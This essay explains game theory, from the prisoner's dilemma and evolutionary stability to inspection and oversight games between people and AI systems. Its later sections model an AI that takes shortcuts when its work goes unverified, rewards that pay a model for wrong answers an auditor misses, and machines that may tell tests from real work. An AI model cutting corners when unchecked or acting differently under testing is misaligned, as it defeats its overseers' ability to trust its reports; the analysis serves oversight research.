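# Game theory as a tool for reasoning about people and machines

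## Games, equilibria and evolutionary stability

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published its founding text, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, in 1944. Economists made game theory a standard tool, biologists began using it widely in the 1970s, and AI researchers now use it to work out how a machine will act towards the people around it.

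A game in this sense is a model that lists the players, the actions open to each, what each player knows when choosing, and the payoff each one gets from every combination of actions. Chess is a game by this definition, and so are two firms setting prices, or a driver and a pedestrian who reach a crossing together. Deciding whether to carry an umbrella is not, because the decision does not affect whether it rains. Riechert and Hammerstein made the same distinction for ecologists, arguing that a modeller needs a game when one animal's success affects another's and can otherwise use ordinary optimisation.

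### The prisoner's dilemma

One small example can illustrate most of the vocabulary. Ann and Ben have agreed to swap goods by post. Each can cooperate (send the goods) or defect (send an empty box), and each must choose before seeing what the other has done. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ann defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

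If Ben cooperates, Ann gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so defection is her best response, meaning the strategy with the highest payoff against what the other player does. If Ben defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so defection is again her best response. One action *dominates* another if it has a higher payoff whatever the opponent does, so defection dominates cooperation. Ben faces the same payoffs, so both defect and each gets 1.

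That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others. Mutual cooperation would give both players 3, but it is not an equilibrium, because either player could get 5 by switching strategy alone. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) uses the term "social dilemma" for any situation like this, where no one has an individual incentive to cooperate although everyone would gain if all did.

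A payoff reflects how a player ranks an outcome after counting everything that player cares about, including guilt, friendship and the other person's welfare. If Ann would feel bad enough about cheating Ben to prefer the honest swap, her 5 should be a smaller number and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. So if real people are nicer than the table implies, as newcomers often object, the payoffs in the table are wrong. Much of the practical difficulty in using game theory is getting the payoffs right before solving the game.

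Information also changes the game. If Ben sees Ann's parcel before he sends his own, he still has two actions but now has four strategies, because a strategy is a rule that covers every situation a player may face. He can always cooperate, always defect, copy Ann, or do the opposite of what she did. Machine-learning researchers call a strategy a "policy". If Ann could be sure that Ben would copy her, she would cooperate and get 3. But once her goods have arrived, Ben gets 5 by defecting and 3 by copying, so she should expect an empty box and send one herself. In other games, a player doesn't know what the other wants, and game theorists use the word "type" for private information that determines a player's payoffs.

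Players can also randomise. A mixed strategy picks among actions with set probabilities. Say that Ann cooperates with probability p and Ben with probability q. Weighting the four cells by their probabilities gives Ann an average payoff of

1 + 4q − p(1 + q)

The term with p is negative for every q, so any chance of cooperating lowers her average payoff and her best p is zero. (Because this payoff is an average, the gaps between payoffs matter as well as their order.) Mixing doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, but some games have no equilibrium without it. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails; one wins a coin if the faces match and the other wins it if they differ. A player whose choice the other can predict loses every time, and in the only equilibrium both players choose heads or tails with equal probability. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players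 and actions has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed.

### Shared interests, opposed interests and the word "cooperative"

The parcel game is a mixed-motive game because Ann and Ben both prefer the honest swap to two empty boxes, but each would also like to cheat. Changing what they care about, without changing the parcels, makes it a different kind of game.

If each player cares about the total payoff, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to both, one-sided defection 5 to both, and mutual defection 2 to both. This is a common-payoff game, in which all players receive the same payoff, and cooperation now dominates. If each player instead cares only about coming out ahead of the other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both worth 0, while a lone defector gets +5 and the victim −5. This is a zero-sum game, because the payoffs in every cell add up to zero. Defection dominates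 again, but now no outcome is better for both players than mutual defection.

Players who share a payoff can still fail to coordinate. If two people are carrying a sofa towards a pair of doors, "both left" and "both right" are each an equilibrium, so they need a convention or a signal to choose the same door. The problem is harder when only one player knows the shared goal, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which models a machine that must learn a person's goal while helping to achieve it.

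"Cooperative" in that name means that the players share a payoff, and AI researchers generally use the word this way. To economists, a cooperative game is a coalitional game, which specifies what each group of players can secure together and asks how the members should divide it. For example, three neighbours might be able to secure 9 together, any two of them 6, and one alone nothing. Then 3 each is the only division of the 9 that no pair could improve on by leaving. Economists call this game cooperative because groups can make binding agreements, even if every neighbour is selfish. By the same usage, the prisoner's dilemma is a non-cooperative game, even when both players choose the action labelled "cooperate".

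### Selection in place of reasoning

Ann and Ben found the equilibrium by thinking about each other, which game theory seemed for decades to require. In *Introduction*, Selten (1991) recalled that strong assumptions about the players' rationality had seemed indispensable, and that it was a surprise when more and more biologists began to apply game theory to animals.

Maynard Smith and Price (1973) started the study of evolutionary games with *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, which asks why fights between members of a species seldom end in serious injury. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash antlers but do not attack when an opponent turns and exposes its flank. The accepted explanation was that all-out fighting would endanger the species. That explanation requires selection to act on whole groups, which Maynard Smith and Price thought effective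 only in rather special circumstances, so they looked for ways that restraint could benefit the individual animal.

*John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory* (Sigmund, 2005) describes earlier work that came close to the idea. The statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher and the geneticist Richard Lewontin both treated whole species as the players, so they missed the competition within a population. William Hamilton modelled that competition in his 1967 work on sex ratios. George Price sent *Nature* a manuscript on retaliation in animal fights. John Maynard Smith reviewed it and found it far too long for the journal, and the two eventually published together.

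Evolutionary game theory keeps the payoff table but drops the assumption that players reason. A strategy becomes a rule of behaviour that an animal inherits, and a payoff becomes a contest's contribution to the animal's reproductive success. Animals whose rules have higher payoffs leave more offspring, so those rules spread.

"The Logic of Animal Conflict" reports a computer simulation of contests between five strategies. Hawk always fights dangerously, while Mouse never does and flees as soon as an opponent turns dangerous. Bully attacks but backs down if the opponent keeps hitting back. Retaliator avoids dangerous tactics until attacked, then answers in kind. Prober-Retaliator does the same, but occasionally attacks first and presses on if the opponent fails to answer. Contestants gained 60 points for winning, lost 100 for a serious injury and lost 2 for a scratch, and those who were uninjured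 could gain up to 20 for a quick finish. Each dangerous move had a one-in-ten chance of seriously injuring the opponent. The program ran 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen possible pairings.

In a population of Hawks, a Hawk's average payoff was −19.5, a Mouse's 19.5 and a Bully's 4.9. Mice and Bullies would therefore multiply, so total war cannot last. In a population of Retaliators, a Retaliator averaged 29.0, a Hawk −18.1, and no strategy did better than Retaliator. Limited fighting can therefore benefit the individual, with no appeal to the good of the species. The result depends on the values assumed. Maynard Smith and Price reported that Hawk would become stable if the chance of serious injury rose from 0.10 to 0.90, or if retreating uninjured carried the same penalty as an injury, as it would for an animal that fights only once in its life.

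### The two conditions for stability

The paper's lasting contribution was a definition. Write E(S, T) for the expected payoff to an individual playing S against an opponent playing T. A strategy S is an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, if it passes the following test against every other strategy T. Against an opponent playing S, it must earn more than T would:

E(S, S) > E(T, S)

If T would earn exactly as much there, S can still pass on a tie-breaker, by earning more against T than T earns against its own kind:

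E(S, T) > E(T, T)

The conditions for evolutionary stability come from comparing average payoffs when a small share e of the population, the mutants, plays T and the rest, the residents, play S. The residents' average payoff is (1 − e)E(S, S) + eE(S, T), and the mutants' is (1 − e)E(T, S) + eE(T, T). When e is tiny, nearly every opponent is a resident, so the terms multiplied by (1 − e) determine which average is higher unless they are equal. This gives the first condition, E(S, S) > E(T, S). If E(S, S) = E(T, S), the residents must do better against mutants than the mutants do against each other, so E(S, T) > E(T, T).

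If S is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), then both players using S is a Nash equilibrium, because no other strategy T can do better against S than S does against itself. But a Nash equilibrium strategy S is not an ESS if some other strategy T does as well against S as S does, and S does no better against T than T does against itself.

In Maynard Smith and Price's simulation, Mouse and Retaliator behave identically when no one attacks, so all four pairings between them give an average payoff of 29.0. Mouse therefore does as well as Retaliator against Retaliator, and the tie-breaker, how each does against Mouse, is also a tie. Maynard Smith and Price called Retaliator an ESS, noting that Mouse does equally well, but it narrowly fails the definition later in the same paper because selection does not stop Mice from drifting in. They also recognised that once Mice exceed 7 per cent of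 the population, probing is advantageous enough for Prober-Retaliators to take over. Prober-Retaliators also fight mostly by the conventions, so the explanation of limited war still holds.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the first condition for an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is enough to show that defection is stable. Against defectors, a defector gets 1 and a cooperator gets 0, so a lone cooperator among defectors leaves fewer offspring.

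### Hawk–Dove

The Hawk-Dove game is the usual introduction to evolutionary stability, and *Biology and Evolutionary Games* (Broom and Křivan, 2016) includes it among the field's standard models. Two animals want a resource worth V. A Hawk fights until it wins or is hurt. A Dove displays, and retreats if the other attacks. When two Hawks meet, each is equally likely to gain V or lose C through injury, so each averages (V − C)/2. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets V and the Dove gets 0. Two Doves average V/2 each.

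Let h be the share of Hawks, and let animals meet at random. Then

Hawk's average payoff = h(V − C)/2 + (1 − h)V

Dove's average payoff = (1 − h)V/2

Subtracting the Dove's payoff from the Hawk's leaves (V − hC)/2. Hawks do better while h is below V/C and worse when h is above it, so the population balances where

h = V/C

provided that C exceeds V. If the prize is worth at least as much as the injury costs, Hawks always have the edge and the whole population fights.

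With V = 4 and C = 10, the population is stable when the fraction of Hawks, h, is 0.4. A Hawk then averages 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2, and a Dove averages 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The animals would all do better in a population of only Doves, where each would get 2, but that population would not last because a single Hawk in it would earn 4.

The answer fits both a population in which four animals in ten always play Hawk and one in which every animal plays Hawk four times in ten. In the second population, h = 0.4 is a mixed strategy, and it should satisfy the two conditions for an ESS. A mutant that plays Hawk with some other probability q does as well against residents as they do against each other, since both actions earn 1.2 there, so the tie-breaking condition decides whether it can invade. In meetings with mutants, residents earn 5(0.4 − q)² more than mutants do, which is positive for every q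 except 0.4, so the mixture is an ESS.

The derivation assumes a single population whose members cannot tell their roles apart. If both animals can see that one owns the territory and the other is an intruder, they can act differently depending on their role, and other equilibria appear.

Maynard Smith and Price found another mixed ESS in contests where nobody can inflict serious harm and whoever persists longer wins a prize. Let the prize be worth v, and let each contestant lose one unit per moment of persisting. No fixed limit is stable, because a mutant that waits slightly longer beats it. The stable rule is to give up at random, with a constant chance of 1/v per moment, so that waiting times follow the density (1/v)exp(−x/v). Against an opponent using this rule, the loss from staying one more instant equals the expected gain from the opponent quitting in that instant, so no waiting time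 does better than any other.

### The replicator equation

An ESS describes a population that has arrived somewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* contrasts this static approach with one that builds an explicit model of how the shares of strategies change. The usual starting point for the dynamic approach is the replicator equation. For each strategy i,

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

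The left side of the equation is the rate at which strategy i's share of the population changes. On the right, xᵢ is its current share, which appears because only existing carriers can pass the strategy on. The term fᵢ is the average payoff to strategy i against the present mix of opponents, and f̄ is the average payoff across the whole population. A strategy grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. Because fᵢ depends on the mix, a strategy that grows also changes the payoffs that determine its later growth.

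For Hawk–Dove the equation reduces to

dh/dt = h(1 − h)(V − hC)/2

With V = 4 and C = 10, the share of Hawks changes at a rate of +0.135 when it is 10 per cent and −0.315 when it is 70 per cent. In both cases it moves towards 40 per cent. In the prisoner's dilemma, if x is the share of cooperators, dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(1 + x), which is negative for every mixture. Cooperators die out because defectors always get a higher payoff, yet the population's average payoff, 1 + 3x − x², falls from 3 when everyone cooperates to 1 when no one does.

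The equation is an idealisation that assumes a very large population, random meetings, offspring that copy their parents exactly, and no mutation. Even then, the population need not settle. When three strategies beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors, their shares can cycle, and Sigmund recounts Maynard Smith's delight at the discovery that male lizards of one species play a game with that structure. Evolution can also produce results that classical reasoning rules out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some dynamic models preserve strictly dominated strategies, which no rational player would use.

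### Two reference works

Maynard Smith owned a standard textbook on games but did not know the large literature on Nash equilibrium. Sigmund reports that Peter Hammerstein, a doctoral student whom Maynard Smith shared with the game theorist Reinhard Selten, introduced him to it. Hammerstein and Selten (1994) later presented the biological branch of game theory to readers of the *Handbook of Game Theory with Economic Applications* in a 65-page chapter, *Game theory and evolutionary biology*. Two decades later, in the same series, *Evolutionary Game Theory in Biology* (Hammerstein and Leimar, 2015) concentrated on models with roots in basic biological theory that had also faced substantial empirical scrutiny.

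*Game theory & animal behavior* (Dugatkin and Reeve, 2000), a collection first published in 1998, is written for students of behaviour. Its fourteen chapters build on the idea that the strategy one individual adopts depends on the strategies of others. Hammerstein opens by explaining evolutionary game theory. The chapters that follow cover foraging, cooperation, contests, communication, family conflict, habitat choice, predators and prey, learning, and human behaviour. Near the end, Richard Gomulkiewicz connects game models with quantitative genetics, and the editors close by arguing that the theory is needed.

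Reviewers differed on how far the collection tests its models. Williams (1998), in *Review of "Game Theory and Animal Behavior"*, thought that some of the more interesting essays tried their models on wild animals but that most kept to theory. The reviewer for *Nature* credited Dugatkin and Reeve with many accounts of experimental tests and clear discussion of the method's limits. Both reviewers can be right if a minority of the chapters contain the tests. A reader who wants to apply one of these models to people or machines should check whether its chapter tests it.

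### Players who are not perfectly rational

Biologists needed a theory for players that do not reason, and the same theory also suits people because they reason imperfectly. Nash had already seen this in his doctoral thesis. In a passage that stayed unpublished for decades, which Sigmund quotes, he gave equilibrium a "mass action" interpretation. Participants need not know the whole structure of the game or reason in complex ways, as long as they learn from experience which strategies work well. Average behaviour in the population can then form an equilibrium that no individual has calculated.

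Ducks competing for food can reach an equilibrium. Siegfried (2006), in *A Beautiful Math*, describes a 1979 experiment in which the biologist David Harper had helpers throw bread to 33 mallards at two spots on a pond, one piece every five seconds at one spot and one every ten seconds at the other. The equilibrium is for 22 ducks to go to the fast thrower and 11 to the slow one, because each duck then gets about 0.55 pieces a minute and any duck that switches gets less. The flock reached almost exactly that split in about a minute. When the pieces differed in size, the ducks still reached the equilibrium, but a little more slowly.

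According to Siegfried, Maynard Smith thought game theory easier to apply in biology than in the human sciences, because expected offspring is an unambiguous measure, whereas it is hard to decide what is rational and people do not behave rationally in any case. Social scientists have adopted the evolutionary version nonetheless, and *Evolutionary Game Theory* (Cressman and Apaloo, 2016) describes a field that long ago expanded beyond biology. This works if some process takes the place of inheritance. People may copy neighbours who seem to be doing well, and a firm may keep whichever version of its software earned more last month. The payoff in such a model has to be whatever drives the copying, which may be a poor measure of anyone's welfare.

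LaCroix and Mohseni's model of adherence to AI ethics guidelines shows the machinery at work on human beings. Each of 100 simulated researchers either follows a norm, at a cost c, or ignores it. From time to time one of them compares payoffs with another picked at random and copies that person's strategy with probability

1/(1 + exp(λ(own payoff − other's payoff)))

where λ sets how strongly payoffs sway the choice. At the value they used, λ = 5, a researcher copies someone earning 0.2 more with a probability of about 0.73, and someone earning 0.2 less with a probability of about 0.27. Mistakes happen, and they grow rarer as they grow costlier.

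Each researcher starts with an endowment of 1 and belongs to a group. Following the norm costs c, so defectors end up ahead of the others in their group by exactly c. If too few members follow the norm, then with probability r everyone in the group loses a fraction m of what they have. When one researcher's choice would tip the group over the threshold, following the norm leaves that researcher with 1 − c and ignoring it leaves 1 − rm on average, so following the norm is better whenever rm is greater than c. One person is more often decisive in a small group than in a large one. LaCroix and Mohseni accordingly found the best prospects for cooperation in small groups with a low cost of compliance and a high perceived risk of failure. They chose the parameters rather than measuring them, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

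## How to write an interaction between a person and a machine as a game

Textbook games specify the payoffs, but someone modelling an interaction between a person and a machine has to decide who the players are, what each can do, who moves first, what each knows, which payoffs to give the machine, and how to allow for human error. Each of these decisions can change the answer.

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an AI system to total a year of invoices. The system can read every invoice carefully, or read some and estimate the rest. The bookkeeper can trust the total or check it against the invoices. Each cell of the payoff table lists the bookkeeper's payoff first.

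| | Machine is careful | Machine takes a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Person trusts | 4, 2 | −4, 3 |
| Person verifies | 3, 2 | 1, −1 |

Verifying the machine's work instead of trusting it lowers the person's payoff by 1 if the machine worked carefully and raises it by 5 if the machine took a shortcut. Taking a shortcut instead of working carefully raises the machine's payoff by 1 if the person trusts the work and lowers it by 3 if the person verifies it.

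Say that neither sees the other's choice before acting. If the machine is careful, the person would rather trust it. If the person trusts it, the machine does better with a shortcut, which gives the person a reason to verify, which makes care the better choice again. No pair of definite actions is a Nash equilibrium, so the equilibrium has to be mixed. Let v be the probability that the person verifies and s the probability that the machine takes a shortcut. The average payoffs are

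Machine: careful 2; shortcut 3(1 − v) − v = 3 − 4v

Person: trust 4(1 − s) − 4s = 4 − 8s; verify 3(1 − s) + s = 3 − 2s

In equilibrium, a player randomises only if both actions give them the same expected payoff, which requires v = 1/4 and s = 1/6. The person's expected payoff is then 2.67 and the machine's is 2.

Game theorists call this an inspection game, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) lists applications from arms control to tax auditing and fare evasion. The machine's payoffs determine how often the person verifies, and the person's payoffs determine how often the machine takes shortcuts. Suppose a designer raises the penalty for a caught shortcut, changing the machine's payoff from −1 to −5. A shortcut now earns the machine 3 − 8v. The person verifies only 1/8 of the time, but the machine still takes shortcuts 1/6 of the time and the person still earns 2.67.

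*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) offered this logic as an explanation for the many field studies that had not found less crime under harsher punishment. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) stated the general principle that when both sides try to outsmart each other, one side's incentives affect only the other side's behaviour. Making verification easier does help the bookkeeper. If verifying takes half as much effort, so that its payoff is 3.5 or 1.5, the probability of a shortcut falls to 1/12 and the bookkeeper's expected payoff rises to 3.33.

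### Players and actions

The bookkeeper is clearly a player, but whether the machine is one depends on the question. If the developer fixed the machine's behaviour before release and will not change it, the machine cannot respond to closer checking, so the developer makes a better second player. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models users and developers this way. Users decide how closely to monitor, developers provide safe or unsafe AI, and the paper follows both through a population. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes both players language models. A "solver" answers questions and an "auditor" decides whether to challenge the answers. A human overseer sets their rewards but is not a player.

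A machine may also act for someone other than the person it interacts with. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) expect that machines will often act on behalf of particular people while affecting others. If a supplier's system prepares the invoice total, the system's payoffs should probably reflect the supplier's interests.

When many copies of a machine are running, it can be unclear how many players the game has. In *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer (2019) considers a fleet of self-driving cars that receive the same updates and learn from one another's data. This sharing makes it awkward to treat each car as a separate agent, but an owner may expect her car to put her safety first. Conitzer points out that the boundaries between agents can differ by purpose. Cars could each favour their own occupants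 but share all their data, or pursue a common objective while limiting what they share.

The list of actions needs the same care. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI agent chooses to "play" (act alone) or "ask", while a person chooses to trust or oversee. The person cannot override the agent when it plays, so oversight works only if the agent asks. Agarwal and colleagues included abstaining as an action for their solver. When they trained a solver on its own, with a reward of 1 for a correct program, 0.1 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong program, it learned to abstain on 97.5 per cent of the validation tasks.

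The modeller must also decide what each action achieves. In the bookkeeper's table, verifying always exposes a shortcut, whereas in *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) the inspector has only some chance of catching a violation. If the bookkeeper's check catches a shortcut with probability d, a shortcut earns the machine 3 − 4dv, and the bookkeeper must verify at a rate of at least 1/(4d) to deter it. If the check catches half of all shortcuts, the bookkeeper has to verify at least half the time. If it catches fewer than a quarter, even verifying every total won't deter the machine from taking shortcuts.

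### Who moves first

Two players move "simultaneously" in game theory if each chooses without knowing the other's choice, even if one acts before the other. If the bookkeeper instead announced that she would verify every total, and kept her word, the machine would do best by being careful, and she would get 3 rather than 2.67. She would do better still by announcing a probability of verifying.

Suppose she commits to verifying with probability v. If v is below 1/4, the machine's best response is a shortcut, and she averages 5v − 4, which is less than −2.75. If v is above 1/4, its best response is care, and she averages 4 − v. So her best commitment is just over 1/4, which earns her about 3.75. This is a leader–follower game, or Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it.

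She verifies about as often as she did in the simultaneous game, but she gains because the machine no longer takes shortcuts. Without a commitment, the machine had to take some shortcuts in equilibrium, because otherwise she would have stopped verifying. Von Stengel proves that the result holds for every two-by-two game with the same circular preferences, provided the inspector prefers compliance to violation at the equilibrium inspection rate. The inspected player earns the same whether or not the inspector commits.

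Keeping the commitment is difficult. Once the machine is careful, each check lowers the bookkeeper's payoff by 1 and finds nothing, so she is tempted to skip it. Von Stengel's inspector uses a roulette wheel or similar device whose probabilities others can confirm. In an office, software could pick the totals to verify and prevent the bookkeeper from skipping any. She should also commit to checking somewhat more often than the threshold, because the payoffs are estimates and hers drops steeply below it. Verifying 24 per cent of the time gives her a payoff of −2.8, while verifying 35 per cent gives her 3.65.

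Commitment also gives the harsher penalty some value to the bookkeeper. If the machine's payoff for a caught shortcut is −5, the bookkeeper can deter shortcuts by committing to verify just over 1/8 of the time, and earns about 3.87. Conitzer notes that real security applications of game theory already compute the best mixed strategy to commit to, rather than a Nash equilibrium.

### What each player knows

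So far each player has known the other's payoffs. Suppose instead that half of all AI systems are of an always-careful type, and that the bookkeeper cannot tell which type she has. In the simultaneous game, the careful systems do not help her. She is indifferent between trusting and verifying when 1/6 of all totals come from shortcuts, so the other half take shortcuts 1/3 of the time and she still earns 2.67. She gains only if the careful type makes up more than 5/6 of all systems. At 90 per cent, she always trusts, the remaining systems always take shortcuts, and she averages 3.2.

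The machine may also lack information. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), only the person knows what determines the reward, and only the AI knows a fact that governs what both will observe after an action. Each round, both update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. The AI sees whether the person chose to trust or oversee only if it asked, so when it acts alone, it can't use that choice to learn what the person wants.

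The standard model to use depends on what the players don't know. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) lists three for interactions between people and AI. A principal–agent game suits a bookkeeper who cannot see how much work the machine did. A signalling game fits better if the machine has information about how reliable its total is and the bookkeeper has to judge that reliability from the machine's wording. In a Bayesian persuasion game, one side decides in advance what evidence the other will get, as a developer might by choosing which test results to publish.

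### Which payoffs to give the machine

The machine's payoffs are the hardest to fill in. The designer presumably intended correct totals, but training may have rewarded totals that human raters accepted, correct or not. The machine's later behaviour may fit another goal better, such as finishing quickly, and only evidence about that behaviour can settle whether it does. A modeller studying what further training will do should use the training reward. One predicting how a finished system will act in a new situation would naturally use the goal that best explains its past behaviour, though several goals may explain the same behaviour.

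Agarwal and colleagues keep the overseer's values separate from the training rewards. A wrong answer that the auditor misses is worth −1.0 to the overseer, but their default reward table gives the solver +0.1 for it. They say a model has an incentive towards a behaviour if training makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. The bookkeeper's 1/4 is therefore the verification rate above which training would push the machine towards care, and a week of extra checks would not change the machine's behaviour unless someone retrained it.

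A designer could also give the machine the person's own payoffs. The machine then gets 4 for care and −4 for a shortcut if the person trusts it, and 3 and 1 respectively if she verifies. Care dominates, so the person's best response is to trust, and both get 4. This does better than any verification scheme because no one has to check. Even a partial match is enough in this example. If the machine's payoff is a weighted average of its old payoff and the person's, trust and care form an equilibrium once the weight on the person's payoff exceeds 1/9.

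Rewards can also change during training. Agarwal and colleagues argue that learning will not generally settle at the mixed equilibrium of their game. They therefore had a controller switch among eight reward tables while a solver and an auditor trained on programming tasks. The share of samples containing a wrong program fell from 62 to 29 per cent, compared with about 60 per cent under each of two fixed tables, though they ran each method only once. On a separate benchmark the solver again made fewer errors, but it abstained so often that it scored below the original model on the overseer's values.

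### Allowing for human error

The result about penalties assumes that the person calculates perfectly. According to Agarwal and colleagues, laboratory experiments confirm that harsher punishment reduces inspection, but offenders respond to the penalty more than the equilibrium predicts. Human error may explain part of this difference.

A common approach treats people as noisily rational: like the simulated researchers in LaCroix and Mohseni's model, they make fewer errors as errors grow costlier. The same formula gives the bookkeeper's verification rate as

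v = 1/(1 + exp(λ(1 − 6s)))

where 1 − 6s is the amount by which trusting beats verifying, and a higher λ means fewer errors. At λ = 2 she verifies 12 per cent of the time even if the machine never takes a shortcut. Only 7.5 per cent of totals need to be shortcuts to raise her rate to the 1/4 at which the machine is indifferent. With the harsher penalty her rate only has to reach 1/8, and shortcuts fall to about 0.5 per cent. A penalty that would be useless against a perfectly rational inspector works when the inspector makes mistakes.

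This kind of error helps because it pushes the bookkeeper's choices towards fifty-fifty, which means she verifies more. Other errors reduce verification. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* describes users who care about volume, skip checks, and take fluent, confident output as a sign of quality. A bookkeeper who verifies 10 per cent of totals out of habit, whatever the machine does, averages −3.5 once the machine adapts to her. A modeller therefore needs evidence about which way people err, as well as how often.

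### When a player is a machine

Most game theory assumes players whose preferences are given, who exist in only one copy, and whose thoughts are private. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) explains how machines can differ on each point.

Designers can choose a machine's preferences, but when several machines interact, getting those preferences nearly right may not prevent a bad outcome. In an example from Conitzer and Oesterheld, two machines each provide part of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 7. The overall quality is the lower of the two, and people care only about that. Each machine's payoff is the overall quality, plus 4 if its own part is worse or 2 if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9. A machine that drops to 6 gets 10, because the overall quality falls by one while its bonus rises by two. The other machine then does best by dropping to 5,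 and so on down to the only equilibrium, in which both choose 0 and get 2. Adding more quality levels can bring the machines' interests as close to people's as one likes without removing the problem. In the invoice example, giving the machine a small share of the person's payoff was enough because the shortcut harmed her far more than it benefited the machine.

A program may also play against a copy of itself, for example in the prisoner's dilemma. Under causal decision theory, a player considers only what its choice causes, so it should defect, because its choice does not affect the other copy's. Evidential decision theory also counts the choice as evidence of what the other copy will do. Since the other copy will probably choose the same way, the player should cooperate. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that philosophers have not settled this dispute and have offered little guidance on building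 machines that follow either theory. A modeller can sometimes avoid the question by treating the designer as the player. A designer who picks one strategy for both copies would pick cooperation.

Programs can read each other's code. Suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two such programs cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting something else, but if their texts differ even trivially, both defect. Oesterheld's more robust program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 1 per cent. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and makes the move that program makes in the simulation. When both players submit this program, the small probability guarantees that the chain of simulations eventually ends, and both programs cooperate.

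Code also lets players make commitments in small steps. In *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, Conitzer describes two players who take turns adding a line of code that cooperates with probability 0.4. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3. A player who refuses to add a line after the other adds the first gets at most 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8. This is less than the 2 from full cooperation, so the player does better to continue towards it.

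If the bookkeeper could read the machine's code well enough to know whether it would be careful, the machine would in effect move first. It would then get 2 for being careful and −1 for taking a shortcut, so it would do best to be careful, and she could trust it and get 4.

People can test a machine in a simulation that it cannot tell from a real situation. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine a regulator who suspects trading programs of using a harmful strategy that is hard to detect in the market. The regulator runs copies of the programs in a simulated exchange and fines the owners of any that use the strategy. The same idea would work for invoices. If the machine cannot tell tests from real work, and the penalty for a shortcut in a test is the same as for a caught shortcut in real work, its best strategy is to be careful once more than 1/4 of its tasks are tests.

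Philosophers disagree about how a program should calculate the chance that it is in a test. Suppose an opponent simulates the program once with probability 1/2 and otherwise not at all. Some philosophers say that the program, when it is about to act, should assign probability 1/2 to there being no simulation, because it has learned nothing new. Others say 1/3, because over many repetitions only one in three of the program's decisions occurs in a case without a simulation. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that, to a first approximation, either answer can lead to good decisions if paired with the right decision theory, which is evidential decision theory for 1/2 and causal decision theory for 1/3.

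None of these devices guarantees cooperation. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, and standard learning algorithms ended up in that equilibrium in the experiments that Conitzer and Oesterheld cite.

### What payoffs can and cannot express

In the Center for Humane Technology's *The World That Game Theory Built*, Professor Sonja Amadae objects that most of what people value, including friendship, love and family, would never enter a game's payoffs. She thinks game theory treats value as something scarce that people compete for, although friendship does not shrink when shared.

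The usual reply to the charge that game theory assumes selfishness is that a payoff only ranks outcomes and can reflect anything a player cares about, as Ann's payoffs reflect her guilt about cheating Ben. The mathematics doesn't require scarcity either. This answers the charge but leaves several problems unsolved.

When players randomise, the gaps between payoffs matter as well as their order. If the bookkeeper's worst payoff changes from −4 to −40, her ranking stays the same, but the equilibrium rate of shortcuts falls from 1/6 to 1/42. Agarwal and colleagues say they read their overseer's values mainly as an ordering, but their method maximises an average, so the gaps matter there too. If no auditor caught any errors, attempting a task would beat abstaining once the chance of success passed 55 per cent. If a missed error scored −10 instead of −1, the order would be the same, but the threshold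 would be 92 per cent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to infer such gaps from a person's choices between gambles, provided those choices are consistent.

Even a ranking may be impossible to get from people in practice. Conitzer points out that a self-driving car can meet exponentially many situations, far more than anyone could rank. He suggests asking for relative judgements, such as how many patients of one type would have to be saved to match the value of saving 100 of another. The method then has to combine several people's answers into one objective, and it assumes that values add up.

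People can have preferences about their own beliefs or other people's motives, which are not outcomes in the ordinary sense. The post *preferences over non rewards* describes a religious believer who avoids sceptical arguments because they want to keep believing. If a machine's honest answer would change what this person wants, the modeller has to decide whether to base the payoff on what they wanted before the answer or after it. The bookkeeper may also care whether a colleague was careful out of loyalty or fear of an inspection. A modeller can list those as separate outcomes, but the payoffs then depend on motives, which the table of actions does not record.

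## Modelling a machine that shares the person's goal but does not know it

The bookkeeper no longer had to check totals once the machine shared her payoffs. But a designer can only copy a person's payoffs into a machine if someone can write them down, and people often misstate what they want. The designer can instead build a machine that pursues the person's payoffs without knowing what they are, and learns about them from what the person does.

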